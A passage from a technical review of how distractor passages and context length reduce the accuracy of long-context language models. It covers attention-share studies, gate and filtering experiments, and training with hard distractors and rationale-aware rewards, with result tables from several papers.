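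Ghaffari and colleagues also gave Gemma-3-4B real search passages, with the gold passage always first. The model answered 55.0% of the questions correctly with 10 passages, 52.5% with 20 and 55.0% with 30. Accuracy did not decline overall, but the test had only 40 questions, and 30 passages may be too few for the limit to matter.

### Does attention predict errors?

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* measured attention and answers in the same trials, using five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models had to complete a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is". Some prompts also included statements that gave codes for other things or a different code for the river.

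The study recorded how much attention the true statement received from the eight heads that had attended to it most in a short prompt. It also measured the loss, which is the drop in the correct code's log probability compared with the short prompt.

Across 126,473 trials, the attention share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while length explained only 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. The estimates for Llama-3.1-8B are similar, with accuracy falling little until the share is fairly low.

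This is the most direct evidence that attention and errors are related, but much of it comes from prompts that give contradictory codes for the river and, like the decoy test on Gemma, don't indicate which one is true. In prompts without contradictory codes, accuracy was 97% to 100%, and attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation in loss. The strong overall relationship may therefore mainly reflect which of several contradictory codes a model favours. The study did not alter the attention to see whether the answers changed, so it can't establish cause.

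In another test, the study blocked attention to neutral filler but kept every remaining word at its original position. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 48% to 54%, compared with 96% to 99% when it could attend to the filler. Accuracy fell even though almost nothing was left to compete with the true statement for attention. The paper attributes the drop to the long gaps that blocking creates between positions, which the model never encountered in training.

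Lee and colleagues examined attention in the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking, using short arithmetic problems that contained irrelevant figures. For example, a problem about a cat and a dog also mentions a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams. The model gave far more strong attention to the irrelevant text when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

The extra attention could result from the mistake. Once a model has started using the wrong number in its working, it is likely to keep attending to that number. These problems are also only a few sentences long, so the result may not hold for long documents.

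Lee and colleagues' finding that uncertainty rises as hard distractors are added has a different weakness. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one candidate for the next token has all the probability and highest when all the candidates are equally likely. They calculated each token's entropy from its ten most likely candidates, then scored each answer using only its ten highest-entropy tokens. A longer answer has more tokens to draw those ten from, so it tends to score higher even if its average entropy is no higher. Models wrote more when distractors resembled the question, so longer answers may account for some of the rise.

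### Closed models and abstentions

Outside researchers can't run these checks on Claude, GPT or Gemini models because the providers don't expose attention scores. The measurements above all come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models may keep a wider margin between the gold passage and hard distractors. This might explain GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect MRCR scores, but only OpenAI could test it.

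Neither formula predicts whether a model will abstain. Gao and colleagues' formula gives the gold passage's share of attention, but a model's response may also depend on how the rest is distributed. Suppose the signed clause in the supply file gets a share of 0.3. The model might give the notice period as "thirty days" if most of the remaining attention goes to the superseded draft, but it might abstain if that attention is spread across hundreds of invoices. None of these studies compared the two situations.

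The theorem by Ghaffari and colleagues doesn't distinguish abstentions from wrong answers either. When the signed clause gets too little attention, one model might always abstain and another might always give the draft's figure. Both would have an *a*₀ of zero, so the theorem sets the same limit on their accuracy. It therefore can't explain why Claude models tended to abstain in Chroma's test while GPT models tended to state a wrong answer.

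## Interventions: removing text, shortening it and training

Adding documents usually adds both length and distractors, so experimenters have to change one at a time to find out which lowers accuracy. These experiments also test possible remedies. If distractors are the cause, a system has to find and remove them, whereas if length is the cause, removing any unneeded text should help.

### Length with nothing to compete

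Ghaffari and colleagues summarize *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, a 2025 paper by Du, Tian and colleagues, as finding that models got worse at solving problems in longer inputs even when they had successfully retrieved the evidence. For example, a model might find a ninety-day notice clause in a long supply file but still miscalculate the last day for giving notice.

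This effect varied between models in Gao and colleagues' results. The table gives the accuracy lost on Natural Questions when the context grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, depending on what surrounded the gold passage.

| Model | Repeated sentence (points lost) | Random passages (points lost) | Hard distractors (points lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.5 | 44.5 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 | 6.0 | 20.5 |
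| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.5 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 10.5 |

The repeated sentence about green grass contains no competing answer, so the first column is the closest measure of the effect of length alone. That effect is large for two of the models and within the noise for the other two. It also depends on the task. On HotpotQA's multi-step questions, Llama-3.1-8B lost 16.5 points with the same filler, while Qwen3-Next-80B gained 1.5.

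The last column mixes both causes, because the longer context also contains far more hard distractors.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* attributes most of the loss to rival statements, which seems to contradict Du and colleagues. But its models only had to copy a code from the text. Length may matter more when a model has to do more than copy the evidence it finds.

The number of documents could be a third cause. Gao and colleagues' passages are all about the same size, so a longer context always contains more of them. Their results therefore can't show whether a thousand short passages are harder for a model than twenty long reports with the same number of tokens. *More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) separates the two factors by varying the number of documents while keeping the total length constant.

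### Removing hard passages or random ones

Gao and colleagues kept the context length fixed in their experiments on the proportion of hard distractors. A real filter deletes passages, which also shortens the context. To find out which change helps, they compared two filters on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using all four question sets.

One filter started with a context that was 80% hard distractors and 20% random passages, and removed only hard distractors. The other started with the opposite mixture and removed only random passages. Both cut about 20,000 tokens at a time. The numbers of hard passages below are estimates that assume 125 tokens per passage.

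| Context (tokens) | Removing hard: share hard | Removing hard: hard passages left | Removing random: share hard | Removing random: hard passages left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 80% | 820 | 20% | 210 |
| 110,000 | 76% | 670 | 24% | 210 |
| 89,000 | 71% | 510 | 29% | 210 |
| 69,000 | 62% | 340 | 38% | 210 |
| 47,000 | 44% | 170 | 56% | 210 |
| 27,000 | 3% | 6 | 97% | 210 |

The two filters raised accuracy by nearly the same amount until the text was down to 47,000 tokens. The first filter did better only in the last step, when it had removed almost all the hard distractors.

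The second filter never removed a hard distractor, so its gains must have come from removing random text. For these two models, deleting random passages helped about as much as deleting hundreds of hard ones, as long as many hard ones remained.

Gao and colleagues show these results only in charts, but their main experiment includes matching mixtures at 128,000, 64,000 and 32,000 tokens and also covers the larger Qwen3-Next-80B. The table uses scores from that experiment to approximate the two filters. Each cell gives accuracy (%) at the three lengths, longest first.

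| Model and question set | Removing hard distractors | Removing random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 65.5 → 72.5 → 81.0 | 64.0 → 72.5 → 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 41.5 → 54.5 → 55.0 | 38.0 → 60.0 → 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 32.5 → 50.0 → 54.5 | 35.5 → 51.5 → 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 23.5 → 41.0 → 45.0 | 22.0 → 37.5 → 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Natural Questions | 78.0 → 82.0 → 85.5 | 82.0 → 81.5 → 82.5 |
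| Qwen3-Next-80B, HotpotQA | 67.0 → 67.0 → 74.0 | 64.0 → 72.5 → 71.0 |

The first halving of the context helped the smaller models a great deal, whichever passages were removed, which agrees with the filtering tests. For the larger model, the choice of passages mattered on Natural Questions and PopQA. Removing hard distractors raised its score by 7.5 points on Natural Questions and 16 on PopQA, while removing random passages raised it by 0.5 on Natural Questions and lowered it by 1.5 on PopQA. The two filters helped it equally only on HotpotQA.

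The scores have standard errors of up to 3.5 points, so small differences in the table mean little. The PopQA result is too large to attribute to this error. Shortening the context may mainly help models that handle long contexts badly.

### Shrinking the context in proportion

As a control, Gao and colleagues cut the context from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping the share of hard distractors fixed at 20%, 50% or 80%. In the 20% version, each step removed 4,000 tokens of hard distractors and 16,000 tokens of easy ones.

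Accuracy rose as the context shrank, and the three curves largely overlapped. Gao and colleagues conclude that once a context contains a fair number of hard distractors, its length affects accuracy more than the exact share of distractors does.

But cutting the text to a fifth while keeping the share of hard distractors constant also cuts their number to a fifth. That number could be what matters, so this control doesn't isolate length as well as they suggest.

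The main results allow a check, since both of the following changes remove three quarters of the hard distractors:

- Keep the context at 128,000 tokens and replace hard distractors with filler, so that their share falls from 80% to 20%.
- Keep the share at 80% and shorten the context to 32,000 tokens.

On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.0 points from the first change and 9.0 from the second, so having fewer hard distractors could account for nearly all of its improvement. Qwen2.5-7B gained 3.5 points from the first and 26.5 from the second, so shortening the text clearly helped it in a way that removing distractors did not.

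### Better search or later filtering

Gao and colleagues conclude that keeping hard distractors out of the search results matters more than filtering them out later. They point out that removing 90% of them may recover only part of the lost accuracy, because the remaining 10% still draw most of the attention.

Deleting a passage before the prompt reaches the model has the same effect as never retrieving it. A filter that removed every hard distractor would therefore work as well as a perfect search, so the advice depends on how thorough real filters are. Gao and colleagues consider it difficult to get the proportion of hard distractors near zero in practice, and they call the last step of their filtering test an idealized case.

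Amiraz and colleagues found that reranking made the wrong passages near the top more distracting, which is a reason to agree. A filter that scores passages by how closely they resemble the question will probably also keep the most convincing wrong ones. In the supply file, it would delete the invoices and keep the superseded draft.

Because Gao and colleagues did not count abstentions separately, the new correct answers could have replaced either wrong answers or abstentions.

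### A gate in front of the model

A stricter filter can also remove the answer. Ghaffari and colleagues measured this risk with a gate, a search step that picks a few passages from the user's text and gives the model only those.

One experiment tested GPT-4.1 on 100 HotpotQA questions that each need two supporting paragraphs. Every question comes with eight distractor paragraphs, and the researchers added more paragraphs from a general pool until the text reached one of seven lengths, from 4,000 to 512,000 tokens. At each length, the model answered every question twice, once from the full text and once from only the 16 paragraphs that a keyword search ranked highest. The researchers put those 16 paragraphs back in their original order, so that only the amount of text changed.

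The researchers chose 16 using a separate set of 100 questions. It was the smallest size they tried that kept both supporting paragraphs at least 90% of the time at every length up to 32,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, ignoring minor formatting differences. The last two columns cover only the questions for which the gate kept both paragraphs.

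| Context (tokens) | Both paragraphs survived (%) | Full text (%) | Gate (%) | Full text, evidence survived (%) | Gate, evidence survived (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94 | 66 | 64 | 66.0 | 68.1 |
| 8,000 | 94 | 65 | 62 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 16,000 | 94 | 68 | 63 | 69.1 | 67.0 |
| 32,000 | 92 | 65 | 65 | 67.4 | 69.6 |
| 128,000 | 86 | 59 | 64 | 64.0 | 70.9 |
| 256,000 | 82 | 59 | 58 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
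| 512,000 | 79 | 57 | 59 | 59.5 | 70.9 |

With the full text, GPT-4.1's performance held steady up to 32,000 tokens and then declined. The gate made no statistically significant difference overall at any length, but this overall result combines two opposite effects.

At 512,000 tokens, the gate kept both paragraphs for 79 questions. GPT-4.1 answered 56 of these correctly with the gate and 47 without it. For the other 21 questions, where the gate removed at least one of the paragraphs, the model answered 3 correctly with the gate and 10 with the full text. The net gain was two questions. A gate in front of the supply file could fail in the same way, by removing the signed clause along with hundreds of invoices.

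The added paragraphs came from a general pool, so most of them probably had little to do with the question. A keyword search removes unrelated paragraphs first and tends to keep those that resemble the question. The gains on the 79 questions are therefore better evidence that a large amount of loosely related text does harm than that the gate removed hard distractors.

### The trade-off as a formula

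Ghaffari and colleagues extend their theorem to cover a gate. In the notation of the theorem, the gate reduces the number of effective distractors from *N* to *K*, which raises the limit on accuracy. The evidence survives with probability *h*. When it does not, accuracy can be no higher than *a*₀. The limit is then

accuracy ≤ *a*₀ + (1 − *a*₀) × *h* × Φ(*b*/σ)^*K*

With the values from the earlier example, the limit is 26% for 1,000 distractors and 87% for 100. A gate that cuts 1,000 distractors to 100 and keeps the evidence 90% of the time raises the limit from 26% to 79%. If it keeps the evidence only 20% of the time, the limit falls to 17%, which is worse than having no gate. The limit is the same with or without the gate when *h*, the probability that the gate keeps the evidence, is about 0.30.

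The paper's version adds the probability of losing the evidence to the limit instead of multiplying by *h*. Its inequality is valid, but the limit rises as the gate loses more evidence, so it can't show the harm caused by losing evidence.

### Letting more paragraphs through

The gate lost more evidence in longer texts because it always kept 16 paragraphs, even when there were about 3,700 to choose from. Ghaffari and colleagues therefore reran it at the three longest lengths, letting it keep more paragraphs.

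| Context (tokens) | Paragraphs kept | Both supporting paragraphs survived (%) | Full text (%) | Gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 64 | 94 | 59 | 62 |
| 256,000 | 128 | 94 | 59 | 64 |
| 512,000 | 192 | 93 | 57 | 64 |

At 512,000 tokens, the gate's advantage grew from 2 points to 7, which is still not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The shortened prompt had about 25,000 tokens, a twentieth of the original, so the gate would save a lot of computing even if it didn't improve accuracy. At 128,000 tokens, keeping 64 paragraphs instead of 16 reduced the advantage from 5 points to 3. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the extra paragraphs brought distractors back, but that drop amounts to only two questions.

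They did not count abstentions, although abstaining would have been the right response to many of the questions whose evidence the gate had removed.

Lee and colleagues tried methods in which a language model reorganizes the context or the prompt. One repeatedly rewrites the prompt, another keeps notes in an external memory, and a third maintains a playbook of advice. None improved accuracy much when distractors were present. The methods often removed only some of the irrelevant text and sometimes discarded information needed for the task. The same distractors can also mislead the model doing the reorganizing.

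### Training on distracting passages

Training leaves the context unchanged and tries to make the model better at ignoring unhelpful text. An early example is *Making Retrieval-augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* by Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2024). According to Amiraz and colleagues, the paper trained models to answer questions correctly with both relevant and irrelevant passages in the prompt, including irrelevant ones sampled from the search results. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) instead used passages without the answer to teach a model when to abstain.

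Amiraz and colleagues tested whether harder distractors make better training material. They paired each of 800 questions from Natural Questions with five passages. One training set used ordinary search results, a second used reranked results, and a third used the most distracting passages their search and writing methods could produce. In half of the third set, one of the five passages contained the answer; in the rest, none did, but the model was still trained to give the correct answer.

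The table compares training two Llama models on ordinary search results with training them on hard distractors. The trained models were tested on new questions with a mix of ordinary, reranked and hard passages.

| Model and test set | Answer in a passage: ordinary (%) | Answer in a passage: hard (%) | No answer in the passages: ordinary (%) | No answer in the passages: hard (%) | Overall: ordinary (%) | Overall: hard (%) |
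|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Natural Questions | 57.1 | 55.6 | 13.3 | 21.4 | 40.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 62.6 | 63.6 | 8.8 | 14.9 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 79.4 | 82.3 | 36.9 | 54.1 | 67.6 | 74.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WebQA | 55.1 | 58.7 | 20.7 | 35.0 | 42.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 62.4 | 59.8 | 21.0 | 32.0 | 46.9 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 73.2 | 71.2 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 49.5 | 50.4 |
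| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 87.1 | 87.0 | 56.8 | 68.9 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WebQA | 59.9 | 59.7 | 28.4 | 36.8 | 48.0 | 51.0 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 7.5%, which corresponds to the smaller model's gain on WebQA (7.6 points in the table). The larger model gained about 1 to 3 points overall. On PopQA, it scored slightly lower than it did after training on reranked results (50.4% against 51.2%).

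Most of the improvement came from questions whose answer was in none of the passages. When a passage contained the answer, the larger model scored slightly lower on all four test sets after training on hard distractors. So the training mainly taught the models to ignore the passages and answer from memory. That helps with a question about a famous film, but not with one about the notice period in a private contract that wasn't in their training data.

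Amiraz and colleagues measured only accuracy, so some of the new correct answers may have replaced abstentions instead of wrong answers. The training may also have made the models guess more, because every example had an answer, even when the passages did not contain it. Joren and colleagues found that training on such examples made a small model stop abstaining entirely.

### Rewarding the right evidence

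Lee and colleagues tried several kinds of training with *NoisyInstruct*, a dataset they built for the purpose. Its examples combine a question and answer with a helpful hint, a distractor, both or neither. They compared four methods:

- Prompting: the prompt guides the model in finding and using information in the text, with no training.
- Supervised fine-tuning: the model learns to imitate example answers.
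- Outcome reward: the model writes its own reasoning and answer, and training reinforces answers that a judge model marks correct.
- Outcome reward plus rationale-aware reward: the model also earns a reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning. The judge compares this part with the correct reference.

The extra reward addresses a weakness of judging only the final answer. A model that reads the draft clause and then guesses "ninety days" would earn the full outcome reward without finding the signed agreement.

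The table gives simple averages of the scores with hard distractors. "All tests" covers the eleven tests in NoisyBench, and "documents" covers the three with questions about retrieved documents.

| Model and tests | Unchanged | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, all tests | 34.4 | 35.5 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, documents | 26.5 | 27.7 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
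| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, all tests | 26.8 | 33.2 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, documents | 18.4 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, all tests | 50.3 | 50.9 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, documents | 48.3 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

Every model had its best average over all tests when trained with both rewards, but this was only about 2 to 3 points higher than with the outcome reward alone. On the document tests, the DeepSeek model did better without the extra reward. The largest model averaged 2.4 points higher than its unchanged version across all tests, a small gain for the amount of training.

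Fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. Amiraz and colleagues' fine-tuned models improved, but they were tested only on short factual questions like those in their training data. Lee and colleagues also tested logic, mathematics and tool use, which require more skills that fine-tuning could damage.

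In this comparison, the unchanged Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 61.0% on MultihopRAG with hard distractors, but the paper's main results give 28.0% for the thinking version of the model. The difference is unexplained. The training results may come from a different version or different settings, so combining the two sets of scores could be misleading.

During training with both rewards, the share of reasoning misled by distractors fell and the outcome reward rose, which suggests that some wrong answers became correct. But Lee and colleagues did not report abstentions in these results, and a similar reward for correct answers lowered abstention in Tülu 3. A model trained this way could therefore choose the signed clause more often when it is in the file, but still answer "thirty days" rather than abstain when the search returns only the draft.
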